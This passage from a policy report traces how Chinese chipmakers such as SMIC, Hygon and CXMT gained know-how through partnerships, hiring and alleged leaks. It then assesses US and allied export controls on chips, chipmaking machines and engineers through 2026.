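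Fabs get some of their know-how from toolmakers, whose engineers install, adjust and repair the machines and have usually seen the same faults at other factories. The Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua lost this help before its plant reached volume production. In May 2016 it had signed an agreement with the Taiwanese manufacturer UMC to develop a process for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of Jinhua's plant at $5.65 billion. The American memory maker Micron accused both companies of stealing its secrets. After the United States restricted Jinhua's supplies in October 2018, American toolmakers withdrew their staff, UMC suspended the project, and the plant stalled.

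UMC later pleaded guilty to a trade-secret charge, but an American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. Jinhua had the building, many of the machines and a partner's process, but still could not finish the work alone. The restrictions also cut off parts and more machines, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from losing the engineers.

### China's first chip partnerships

By the 1980s, Chinese officials had learned that buying machines was not enough. State-owned factories had imported 24 second-hand production lines by 1985, but only one factory met its targets (VerWey 2019, *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy*). An American researcher who visited a Shanghai factory around that time found it making chips 10 to 15 years out of date, with yields as low as 20 to 40 percent.

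The government then tried partnerships. Under a plan called Project 908, the state-owned company Huajing would build a modern fab with help from the American company Lucent. Officials spent years arguing about the location, the machines and the source of the technology, and the fab was well behind the leaders by the time it opened in 1997. Lucent had trained Huajing's workers and engineers, but the fab had no orders most of the time, so they got little practice. Huajing lost 240 million yuan that year.

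Project 909 avoided these delays. In 1997 the new state-owned group Hua Hong formed a joint venture with the Japanese company NEC. NEC invested $200 million for 28.6 percent of the shares, and Hua Hong put in $500 million for the rest. NEC managed the plant for the first five years and promised to keep it profitable. Tech Monitor reported that the plant began making memory chips seven months early, after pressure from the Chinese government.

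The plant reached production so quickly partly because the Chinese side did little of the work. NEC copied the layout of an existing factory and, as VerWey explains, staffed it mainly with Japanese engineers. This kept the venture on schedule but limited what Chinese engineers learned. Hua Hong's design companies also struggled to create products that needed such an advanced process, and succeeded mainly with simple chips for SIM cards and smart cards.

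Memory prices then collapsed, and Hua Hong lost 700 million yuan in one year. It changed partners and turned the plant into a contract manufacturer. The joint venture had reached licensed production in about two years, but outsiders could infer almost nothing about Chinese skill from that timing. Forecasters should therefore check who is running the machines when a new plant opens.

### SMIC: a licence, hired engineers and two lawsuits

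SMIC, now China's most advanced chip manufacturer, relied more on hiring than on a joint venture. Richard Chang founded it in Shanghai in 2000, after working for Texas Instruments and then running a Taiwanese chipmaker. It began volume production in 2002. Many of its engineers were ethnic Chinese who had worked in the United States, Taiwan and Singapore. They brought the kind of experience that Hua Hong's staff could not get from NEC's plant.

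TSMC sued SMIC in the United States in December 2003, alleging that SMIC had hired more than 100 former TSMC employees and asked some of them to bring trade secrets. SMIC agreed in 2005 to pay $175 million. TSMC sued again in 2006, accusing SMIC of breaking that agreement, and a California jury found against SMIC in November 2009. SMIC then agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC shares and warrants worth about a tenth of the company. The cases are strong evidence that SMIC got some of its early know-how from TSMC without permission, but we can't tell from them how many years this saved SMIC.

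SMIC also learned from partners with their consent. In December 2007 it licensed IBM's 45 nm process, but it didn't earn sizeable revenue from that generation until around 2012, partly because of money troubles and a change of management. In 2015 it formed a joint research company with Huawei, the American chip designer Qualcomm and imec, a Belgian research centre, to develop a 14 nm process.

Two years later SMIC hired Liang Mong-song, a well-known engineer who had worked for TSMC and Samsung. SMIC began making 14 nm chips in volume in late 2019. In a resignation letter in December 2020, Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had taken the company from 28 nm to 7 nm in about three years. Liang, who stayed after all, had an obvious reason to stress his own contribution. He arrived in the middle of the joint research, so the dates can't show whether his work or the joint research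 mattered more.

| Generation | TSMC starts volume production | SMIC | Lag | Known outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45/40 nm | 2007 | About 2012 | About 5 years | IBM licence |
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years | Qualcomm as partner and customer |
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years | Joint research, Liang's arrival |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2023 | 5 years | Experienced engineers, foreign machines |
| 5 nm class | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years | Experienced engineers, foreign machines |

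SMIC has stayed about four to five years behind the leading companies since the IBM licence, even though it had willing partners for the older generations and faced tight restrictions on the newer ones. VerWey, citing earlier research, puts the lag at only one to two years, which may be fair for SMIC's first years but doesn't fit these later dates.

The dates overstate SMIC's progress. They don't reflect cost or volume, and SMIC's newer processes are further from their TSMC equivalents than you would expect from the names. SMIC makes its 7 nm and 5 nm-class chips without EUV machines, using older machines to print the finest patterns in several passes. Each extra pass adds steps and cost and makes a fault more likely.

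The origin of the 7 nm process is also uncertain. In 2022 the analysis company TechInsights examined a SMIC chip from a Bitcoin-mining machine and said that the first images suggested a close copy of TSMC's process. Images of the finished chip cannot show whether engineers used stolen files, relied on what they remembered from earlier jobs, cut open TSMC's chips, or reached some of the same solutions independently.

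### AMD and Hygon

In 2016 the American chip designer AMD agreed to help a Chinese company make server processors in return for $293 million in licence fees, plus royalties on later sales. AMD badly needed money, having lost $660 million the year before. Like McDonnell Douglas in airliners, it was the weaker competitor and had more to gain from sharing than the market leader did.

AMD's partner was THATIC, an investment company with links to the supercomputer maker Sugon and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. AMD and THATIC set up two joint ventures because AMD could extend its rights to the x86 instruction set only to a company it controlled. AMD's processors use x86, the basic commands that most PC and server software relies on, and AMD shares the rights to it with Intel.

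| Venture | AMD's share | THATIC's share | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics | 51% | 49% | Holds the licensed technology and has the chips made |
| Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design (Hygon) | 30% | 70% | Adapts the design and sells the chips |

Before its first-generation Zen processors went on sale, AMD licensed their design for use in Chinese servers. The design was much newer than the technology American companies usually sent abroad in the deals Mansfield and Romeo studied. AMD did not license later generations of Zen, and it couldn't teach Hygon, its Chinese partner, to manufacture chips because it had sold its factories years before.

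The first Hygon chip, the Dhyana, went into production in 2018, two years after the agreement. It was effectively licensed production of an AMD design. Hygon's engineers told Linux developers that the chip shared most of its architecture with AMD's. The technology site AnandTech tested one in 2020 and found that its core was very close to the first Zen design, but that the chip used Chinese encryption methods in place of the usual ones and did some calculations more slowly.

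The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2019 that some American defence officials had tried to stop the deal and that its unusual structure had helped it escape a formal security review. AMD replied that it had briefed the government since 2015 without objection and had protected its technology against reverse engineering. The same month, the United States put Hygon, the other venture and Sugon on a list of companies that American firms need a licence to supply, after which AMD ended its support.

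Hygon carried on, releasing new processors in 2020, 2022 and 2024. Its revenue rose from 379 million yuan in 2019 to about 9.2 billion in 2024. Chinese government offices and state-owned companies were under pressure to replace American processors, so the sales partly reflect a protected market. Those sales still gave Hygon the money to keep a design team together.

It is hard to measure how far Hygon's later chips moved beyond AMD's design. The 2024 generation has up to 64 cores, compared with 32 in the first, but adding cores is easier than redesigning them. A product plan reported in 2025 describes a chip with 128 cores that can each run four tasks at once. AMD's Zen cores run two, so Hygon would have had to change a central part of the design. However, the plan is weaker evidence than independent tests of a finished chip.

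| Milestone | Event | Lag from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed production | Dhyana, 2018 | 2 years |
| Own design, weak claim | First chip after AMD's support ended, 2020 | 4 years |
| Own design, stronger claim | 64-core generation, 2024 | 8 years |
| Parity | Not reached | More than 10 years |

The American listing came after AMD had handed over a complete design. It kept Hygon from getting the later, much improved generations of Zen, but Hygon still had the first. Siemens and Kawasaki gave Chinese train makers a similar start, and in both cases Chinese engineers went on to modify the product after its original designers had left.

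Hygon also sells AI accelerators that resemble AMD's graphics processors and run similar software, but the licence AMD announced was for server processors. The public evidence doesn't show whether the resemblance comes from the partnership, from AMD's openly published software or from engineers who had worked on similar chips.

### Where China's AI hardware stands in late 2026

Chinese companies now have a product, or at least a prototype, at every important stage of making AI chips. They are much closer to the leaders in chip design than in manufacturing equipment. The table compares each Chinese product with its nearest foreign equivalent, which is often several generations older than today's best.

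| Stage | Chinese product | Nearest foreign equivalent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Huawei Ascend 950, due in 2026 | Nvidia H100, 2022 | Half the speed, four years later |
| Logic manufacturing | SMIC 5 nm-class process, 2025 | TSMC 5 nm, 2020 | 5 years, and less dense |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT's HBM3, planned for 2026 | SK Hynix's HBM3, 2022 | 4 years or more |
| Older (deep ultraviolet) lithography | Yuliangsheng scanner, on trial in 2025 | ASML scanner, about 2008 | 17 years or more |
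| EUV lithography | Prototype that produces light, 2025 | ASML prototype, 2001 | 24 years |

Huawei announced in September 2025 that its Ascend 950 AI chip would perform a million billion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, about half the speed of Nvidia's H100. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which joins 384 of the older Ascend 910C chips, is about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system but uses about four times as much power. A buyer with plenty of electricity can accept that, so the gap between complete systems is smaller than the gap between chips. But this method doesn't solve Huawei's chip shortage, because each system needs so many chips.

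Huawei has several Chinese rivals. Cambricon grew out of research at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A former head of Nvidia's business in China founded Moore Threads, and former AMD engineers founded MetaX. These companies gained foreign experience by hiring people rather than through partnerships with Nvidia or AMD.

TechInsights found in December 2025 that SMIC was making Huawei's newest phone processor with a 5 nm-class process that had a much lower transistor density than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. By the second quarter of 2026, TSMC was two generations ahead of SMIC, earning 30 percent of its wafer revenue from 3 nm chips and 3 percent from 2 nm chips.

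SMIC doesn't publish yields, but the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 percent of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. If that refers to a piece of silicon of about 6.5 square centimetres, the yield formula implies about 0.14 faults per square centimetre, and about 87 percent of small phone chips made in the same factory would work. SMIC may therefore have been running its process better than the 40 percent figure suggests. But the formula ignores spare circuits, which let some chips work despite faults, so the true number of faults would be higher. The figure is also nearly two years old and describes the 7 nm generation, so it shouldn't be applied to the newer process.

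CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory, in 2026, when SK Hynix was already two generations ahead. Huawei has announced its own high-bandwidth memory for the Ascend 950 but didn't say who would manufacture it. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output suggest that memory may limit Chinese accelerators more than logic does.

CXMT learned to make ordinary memory from millions of technical documents it obtained from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and from former Qimonda engineers it hired. In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors accused former Samsung employees of passing much newer memory technology to CXMT, and alleged that one had copied the details of hundreds of process steps by hand. If the prosecutors are right, documents helped CXMT a great deal, but mainly because its staff already knew how to run a memory factory.

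**Lithography.** The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a deep ultraviolet machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company. Most of the machine's parts were Chinese, and it was unlikely to enter volume production before 2027. Engineers designed it to make 28 nm chips but hoped it could make 7 nm chips with several passes. Its comparison with ASML's 2008 machine is based on the Chinese machine's reported abilities, since nobody has published a full test.

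Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year. It filled almost an entire factory floor and produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The team included former ASML engineers, who relied on reverse engineering and parts from older machines. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

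ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype to chips on the market. The Chinese team knows that EUV works and has seen how ASML solved many of the problems, so adding 18 years to 2025 and forecasting 2043 would repeat Kawasaki's mistake of judging a follower by the pioneer's timetable. But the train makers had the original builders in their factories and bought parts from them freely. The lithography team has neither advantage, so a forecast as short as the trains' lag would be hard to justify.

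**Software.** Chinese chips can now train large AI models. Huawei's researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), on about 6,000 Ascend chips, using about 30 percent of the chips' theoretical speed. Huawei's engineers knew the hardware better than any customer could, so the result is weak evidence of how easy the chips are to use.

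LongCat 2.0 is more informative because it shows that the skill of training models on Chinese chips has spread beyond the companies that design them. Its developer, Meituan, is best known for delivering food. DeepSeek, however, failed when it tried to do the same with R2. A finished model also doesn't show how many training runs crashed or how much longer training took than it would have on Nvidia's chips, so there is no reliable measure of the software gap in years.

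### What came from partnerships?

The Hoover Institution's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* (2023) reports that leading companies such as Hua Hong and SMIC drew on foreign talent, foreign capital, and technology obtained by legal and illicit means. The mix varied a lot between companies.

| Company or project | From partnerships | From other sources | What the evidence can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
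| Hygon's processors | A complete AMD design | Its own later changes | How much of AMD's core remains |
| SMIC | IBM's 45 nm process, joint research on 14 nm | Hired engineers, foreign machines, TSMC's secrets, its own trials | Memory, copying and independent work at 7 nm |
| Huawei's Ascend | Practice as a TSMC customer | Mainly its own research | What its engineers learned from TSMC's design rules |
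| CXMT | No large joint venture | Qimonda's files, hired engineers, alleged leaks from Samsung | How far it could have got without the alleged leaks |
| EUV prototype | No cooperation from ASML | Former ASML engineers, reverse engineering, state research | How much the researchers found out for themselves |

Only Hygon owes most of its first product to a partnership. Among the others, hiring is the source that appears most often, which fits the evidence from Chinese carmakers. But hiring is better documented than domestic research. Journalists can trace an engineer's career and courts examine stolen files, while nobody outside SMIC sees the thousands of failed trials behind a better yield. Counting the known cases will therefore understate the contribution of domestic research.

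Even complete records would not give each source a fixed share, because each source's effect depends on the others. Suppose a company needs 12 years to develop a process by itself, 11 with a licence, 8 with experienced engineers and 5 with both. The licence saves one year without the engineers and three years with them. The delay a government causes by blocking a licence therefore depends on who already works for the recipient. SMIC had hundreds of experienced engineers when it signed with IBM, whereas Huajing had few when Lucent's trainers arrived.

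## What can governments do to slow the spread, and has it worked?

Governments can block exports of chips and chipmaking machines, stop engineers from helping foreign factories, ban joint investments, and limit who can rent chips over the internet. American controls have denied Chinese companies access to particular products for years. It is less clear how much the controls have slowed those companies in learning to make the products themselves, because they also gave the companies a reason to try harder.

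The American agency in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences.

| What the measures restrict | Main measures | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and machines | US rules of October 2022 and later revisions; Dutch and Japanese rules on machines | In force, though BIS now reviews some AI chip sales to China case by case |
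| Engineers and know-how | US limits on its own citizens and companies; Taiwanese and South Korean secrecy laws | In force |
| Investment and ventures | US outbound investment rules; conditions on CHIPS Act subsidies | In force, with new investment rules due by March 2027 |
| Foreign-owned plants in China | Licences for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC | Annual since the start of 2026 |
| Remote use of chips | US rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |

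### Chips and machines

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, or to sell machines to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. For logic chips, "advanced" meant roughly the 16/14 nm generation or newer. The rules also cover chips made in other countries with American technology. Nearly every fab uses American machines, so the United States can restrict what TSMC makes for Huawei.

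Nvidia responded by designing chips for China with slower connections between them, and a year later BIS changed its thresholds to cover those chips too. The 2023 revision also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 confirming that this requirement was still in force. Some exporters had apparently thought it had lapsed. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* tightened the rules on chipmaking machines and added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

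The United States needs other governments to restrict sales of some chipmaking machines. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Reuters report that American officials persuaded the Dutch government in 2019 to cancel a licence to sell an EUV machine to SMIC. The Netherlands and Japan added their own limits on other advanced machines in 2023.

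The US loosened its chip export rules in January 2026. BIS had presumed it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap a product's shipments to China and Macau at half of its shipments to American customers. If Nvidia had sent 600,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could send up to 300,000 to China and Macau. But shipments had stopped by late November, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. By then, a White House adviser was talking about tighter controls.

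BIS has also suspended a rule that extended its restrictions on listed companies to any business they own at least half of. It issued the rule in September 2025 because a listed company could otherwise buy through a subsidiary. The suspension began that November as part of a truce with China, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs it to 10 January 2027.

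### Engineers and know-how

Since October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a licence to help a Chinese fab make advanced chips, even if they supply no American product. Before then, according to CSIS, toolmakers' staff could legally plan a Chinese fab, install its machines and solve problems in production. Industry sources told CSIS that foreign companies sometimes also did contract research on advanced processes for Chinese clients. Tacit knowledge passes through this kind of contact, so the limits on people may slow learning more than the limits on machines do.

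The limits have gaps. At least as of November 2024, toolmakers could still support Chinese fabs that make older chips, and much of what a technician learns by keeping one etching machine running applies to the next model. BIS also exempted Americans who work for companies based in allied countries, so it is mainly up to the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop their own companies' engineers.

American export law also covers know-how shared within the United States. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in Texas, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the employee's home country, and the company may need a licence. The licence requirement can keep a process recipe from a Chinese engineer, but it can't take away her general skill at diagnosing machine faults.

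Taiwan and South Korea have more engineers who have run advanced fabs, so their laws may matter more. Since 2022, Taiwanese courts have been able to imprison people for up to 12 years for passing certain core technologies to China. Chinese companies need permission to recruit in Taiwan, and people who worked on core technologies with government funding need permission to travel to China. South Korea has its own list of core technologies that require approval to export, and in 2025 it raised the maximum fine for leaking them abroad to 6.5 billion won (more than $4 million).

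Prosecutors can more easily prove that someone stole files than that they used what they remembered. The former Samsung employee accused of helping CXMT allegedly took handwritten notes, which left evidence. These laws also came too late to stop SMIC from hiring experienced Taiwanese engineers in its early years.

### Ventures, subsidies and foreign-owned plants

Since January 2025 the US Treasury has banned Americans from investing in Chinese companies that make advanced chips, chip-design software or the main chipmaking machines. The ban includes joint ventures. Investors must report deals involving less advanced chips, so AMD would now at least have to tell the Treasury about a venture like Hygon. Congress put the system into law in December 2025 and gave the Treasury 450 days to write new rules. Technology licences that involve no investment fall outside this system but are still subject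 to the export rules.

The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidises chip factories in the United States. Companies that accept a subsidy can't significantly expand advanced chip production in China for ten years, and the government can reclaim the money if a company does joint research or licenses sensitive technology with certain Chinese companies. These conditions apply to TSMC and Samsung, which both accepted subsidies and are two of the companies with the most chipmaking expertise to share.

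Foreign companies also own chip plants in China outright. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi, and TSMC makes 16 nm and older chips in Nanjing. Until the end of 2025, these plants had standing permission to import American machines. BIS then replaced this with annual licences, starting with 2026. When it announced the change, BIS said it intended to let the companies keep their plants running but not expand or upgrade them.

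Chinese staff have less to learn at a plant that stays at its current generation of technology. But if the plant becomes too outdated to make money and closes, its experienced engineers will need new jobs, and Chinese memory makers would be obvious employers. Among carmakers, most of the experienced staff who left a joint venture for a Chinese company went to one that had no share in the venture. A government that restricts a foreign plant too tightly could speed up such moves.

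### Chips rented from abroad

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after it has bought the chips. Systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts are exempt.

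Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

An operator therefore reaches the limit with about 760 H100s, while ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies remotely use the equivalent of about a million. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's computing across several buildings. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

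The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's parent company is American. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its restricted list on 23 November.

Most of this limits the use of chips and does nothing to stop Chinese companies from learning to make them. It may even help Huawei, since a company that can no longer rent Nvidia chips is more likely to buy Ascends. But one part will make it harder for newer Chinese designers to learn from a leading fab the way Huawei learned from TSMC. Foreign fabs already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless they had certain kinds of evidence otherwise. The new rule leaves designers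 from China and some other countries with fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

### What companies do for themselves

Companies also protect their know-how when no law requires it, for example by sharing only an older generation of technology. TSMC opened its Nanjing plant in 2018 with its 16 nm process, three years after starting that process in Taiwan. This approach stops working once a competitor offers the recipient something newer, as Kawasaki and its rivals did with China's railways ministry.

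A company can also divide the work so that the know-how at any one site isn't enough to be useful alone. Minyuan Zhao, in *Conducting R&D in Countries with Weak Intellectual Property Rights Protection* (2006), used patents to study American companies with laboratories in such countries. The companies tended to make more internal use of technologies from those laboratories. This suggests that the inventions depended on other things the company knew, so an employee who left with one would have only part of what she needed. But dividing the work also keeps the company's own engineers from learning from one another, and it is hard to do in a fab, where a fault found at one step may come from another step weeks earlier.

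The most reliable protection is probably to keep making the hardest parts at home, as GE did with the core of its jet engine. This works best if the recipient can't design a product that doesn't need the part. Chinese engineers designed one that didn't need System 12's chips, but nobody has found a way to make an EUV machine without extremely precise mirrors, which ASML gets from the German company Zeiss. The supplier also has to withhold the part from the start. Alstom refused to share its fastest trains, but by then China had a fast train of its own.

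As Choi and colleagues argue, companies ignore the harm that a leak does to their competitors, but governments can take it into account.

### Forced transfer and China's own controls

Governments have also used trade law. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on Chinese goods after an investigation into forced technology transfer, and the European Union opened a WTO case. Since 2020, China's investment law has banned officials from using administrative powers to force transfers. Trade law can help a company that wants to refuse a transfer, but it has little effect on deals like AMD's with Hygon or IBM's with SMIC, where the seller wanted the money.

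China also restricts its own technology exports. According to The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026), Chinese researchers have listed 63 technologies that might benefit from export limits. Sinica Podcast's *Trivium Weekly Recap* describes the list as a pilot that includes a technology only if China leads or is competing for the lead, a restriction could be enforced, and it would hurt China less than its rivals. If the list became law, it could affect the reverse joint ventures that Chinese carmakers now offer.

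Both countries also use export controls as bargaining chips. China banned exports of goods with military uses to 16 American organisations in April 2025 and later suspended the ban. It extended the suspension for two months on 9 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The American extension for subsidiaries took effect the same day. Forecasters can't assume that today's rules will last, even if the technology they cover remains just as sensitive.

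### What did the Cold War controls achieve?

The longest-running example of such controls was COCOM, which restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Officials from the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan met in Paris to agree on lists of technologies with both civilian and military uses. COCOM was not based on a treaty. A related body covered exports to China. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) draw three lessons from COCOM for today's controls on China.

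Lists of controlled technologies tend to grow. COCOM's members wanted to restrict only military technology, but almost any advanced industry can strengthen an army, and American officials pressed for more controls whenever relations with Moscow got worse. A 1976 report for the Pentagon argued for protecting the know-how to design and make products instead of the products. That is a sensible way to slow the spread of capability, but know-how has so many uses that the controls became even broader. Longer lists are harder to enforce and cost companies more sales, which tempts governments to ignore violations.

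The second lesson is that technology leaks despite controls. In 1987 American analysts found that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers than before. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had broken COCOM's rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not absorb the technology it obtained. They expect controls to work less well against China because its companies can absorb such technology.

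High absorptive capacity could also make controls more effective. In Cohen and Levinthal's equation, a firm with high absorptive capacity gains more from outside knowledge, so it also loses more when cut off from it. A control without leaks would therefore hurt China more than it hurt the Soviet Union, while each leak would also help China more. If so, Lind and Mastanduno's argument is more a reason to enforce controls well than a reason to expect little from them.

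Their third lesson is that controls cause quarrels between allies. COCOM's members accused one another of cheating even though they traded little with the Soviet Union and agreed that it threatened them. American allies today trade much more with China and feel less threatened by it. The United States has also again used its own laws to make foreign companies comply.

Lind and Mastanduno also report evidence that COCOM had some effect. Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of Soviet acquisition of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. He was judging his own programme, and the lead had other causes as well. The controls can't have delayed the Soviet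 Union by more than the whole lead, unless it would otherwise have been ahead. Soon afterwards the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviet military catch up in its use of chips faster than expected.

### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Critics of today's controls argue that they push China to replace foreign technology sooner. *Innovation under Pressure*, a 2026 article in American Affairs, argues that the controls forced China's chip industry to advance faster and that replacing foreign chipmaking machines is now Beijing's top industrial priority. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* agrees that the controls clearly accelerated a long-standing drive for self-reliance. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, September 2026) covers a report that concluded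 Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions.

The clearest example on the other side of the argument is the Chinese memory maker YMTC, which began replacing its American suppliers in 2019. The effort used more than 800 full-time staff from YMTC and its suppliers. CSIS points out that no significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time. The company had seen the United States cut ZTE off from American chips in 2018 and feared it would be next.

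In a survey by the U.S.-China Business Council, 82 percent of American companies with delayed export licences said that a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order (Khalid 2026, *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*). These companies want faster licences, which may have influenced their answers, and the foreign products may not be as good. The survey is still a reason to doubt that controls achieve much on goods that several countries make.

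Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted to replace foreign chip technology long before the controls began. A 2006 national plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and the targets in an official 2015 roadmap included domestic immersion lithography machines (the most advanced deep ultraviolet kind) before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that Beijing wants to buy American chips and build up its own industry at the same time. If so, selling China more chips won't persuade it to stop developing its own.

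CSIS adds that China has advanced quickly in industries without such controls. The United States did not restrict the machines that make solar cells, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines. Tesla helped train a network of Chinese suppliers that now also sell to its competitors. CSIS cites a Bernstein Research analysis in which the complexity of each technology predicted China's progress better than the controls did. Research spending at eight Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021.

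Controls have clearly delayed some companies by years. Huawei's best phone chip in 2020 came from TSMC's 5 nm process. After the United States cut off that supply, Huawei had to wait until 2023 for a 7 nm chip from SMIC and until 2025 for one from a 5 nm-class process, which put it roughly back where it had been five years earlier. China also appears to have missed its 2015 target for lithography, since SMIC was still testing a domestic immersion machine in September 2025.

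But Huawei's loss of access to TSMC may have helped SMIC. If TSMC had kept making Huawei's chips, SMIC would have lost its most demanding customer and the practice it got from Huawei's orders. A control that sets back China's products can therefore also speed up its learning.

CSIS distinguishes between wanting to replace foreign suppliers and being able to. It suggests that the controls of 2018 to 2020 made Chinese companies more eager to buy Chinese machines, but left Chinese toolmakers free to buy foreign parts and hire foreign experts. The rules of 2022 and 2023 took away much of that help. If this is right, the early controls were the most likely to backfire, because they warned China without cutting off much foreign help. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, takes a middle position, arguing that controls can delay China but can't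 secure a lasting American lead without investment at home.

### What comparison would show the effect?

Chinese companies were already improving before 2022, so their improvement since then doesn't show the effect of the US controls. A better test would compare two kinds of chipmaking machine that are equally hard to make, only one of which the United States restricted. Suppose Chinese makers' share of the Chinese market rose from 10 to 25 percent for the restricted kind and from 10 to 18 percent for the other. Of the 15-point rise for the restricted kind, 8 points would probably have happened anyway, so we would attribute the other 7 to the controls.

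Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, roughly makes this comparison for 2025. Chinese toolmakers gained market share in chipmaking machines, especially those that deposit material, etch it or implant ions (charged atoms that change how silicon conducts). They lost some share in every major type of machine for assembling, testing and packaging chips, which the controls mostly don't cover. This fits the critics' view. But Beijing's subsidies may also have favoured chipmaking machines, and lithography, which faces some of the tightest controls, remained one of China's weakest areas.

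Three problems would make even a careful comparison difficult. Governments tend to restrict the technologies that are hardest to copy, so slow progress in those could be due to the difficulty alone. Companies such as YMTC react before any control applies to them, so the period before the controls is a poor baseline. And one company may make both restricted and unrestricted machines, and apply what it learns from one to the other.

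Market share is also a weak measure of skill. A Chinese fab that can't buy an American machine may accept a worse Chinese one, so the Chinese maker's share will rise even if its machine hasn't improved. Sales outside China would be more informative, because buyers there can choose freely. Researchers could also compare the machines directly, by how many wafers each processes in an hour and how many faults it causes. Chinese toolmakers were still far behind in 2023, when CSIS put their share at about 10 percent of sales in China and 3 percent worldwide.

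Scenarios from Rhodium Group show that the answer matters a lot for policy. The table gives the group's estimates of how many times more computing power the United States will have in 2030 than Chinese companies will be able to use, including power from foreign chips.

| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with Chinese access through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
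| Strict controls, well enforced | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls widen the gap in both columns, but this comparison assumes that the controls don't affect how fast Chinese production grows. If the critics are right that strict controls cause the fast growth, the choice is between loose controls with slow growth and strict controls with fast growth, and the American lead is fivefold either way. If controls have little effect on Chinese production, or slow it, strict enforcement gives a much larger lead. Rhodium Group expects an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two.

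### Before or after the know-how has moved

How much a control can achieve depends partly on what the recipient already has.

| When the control came | Case | What the recipient already had | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | EUV machines, 2019 | No machine | A prototype in 2025 that had not made working chips |
| During the transfer | Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | A building, many machines and an unfinished process | The plant stalled |
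| After the transfer | Hygon, 2019 | A complete AMD design | New processors in 2020, 2022 and 2024 |
| After many sales | Deep ultraviolet lithography, from 2023 | Hundreds of machines and staff who could run them | Chinese fabs moved on to 5 nm-class chips |

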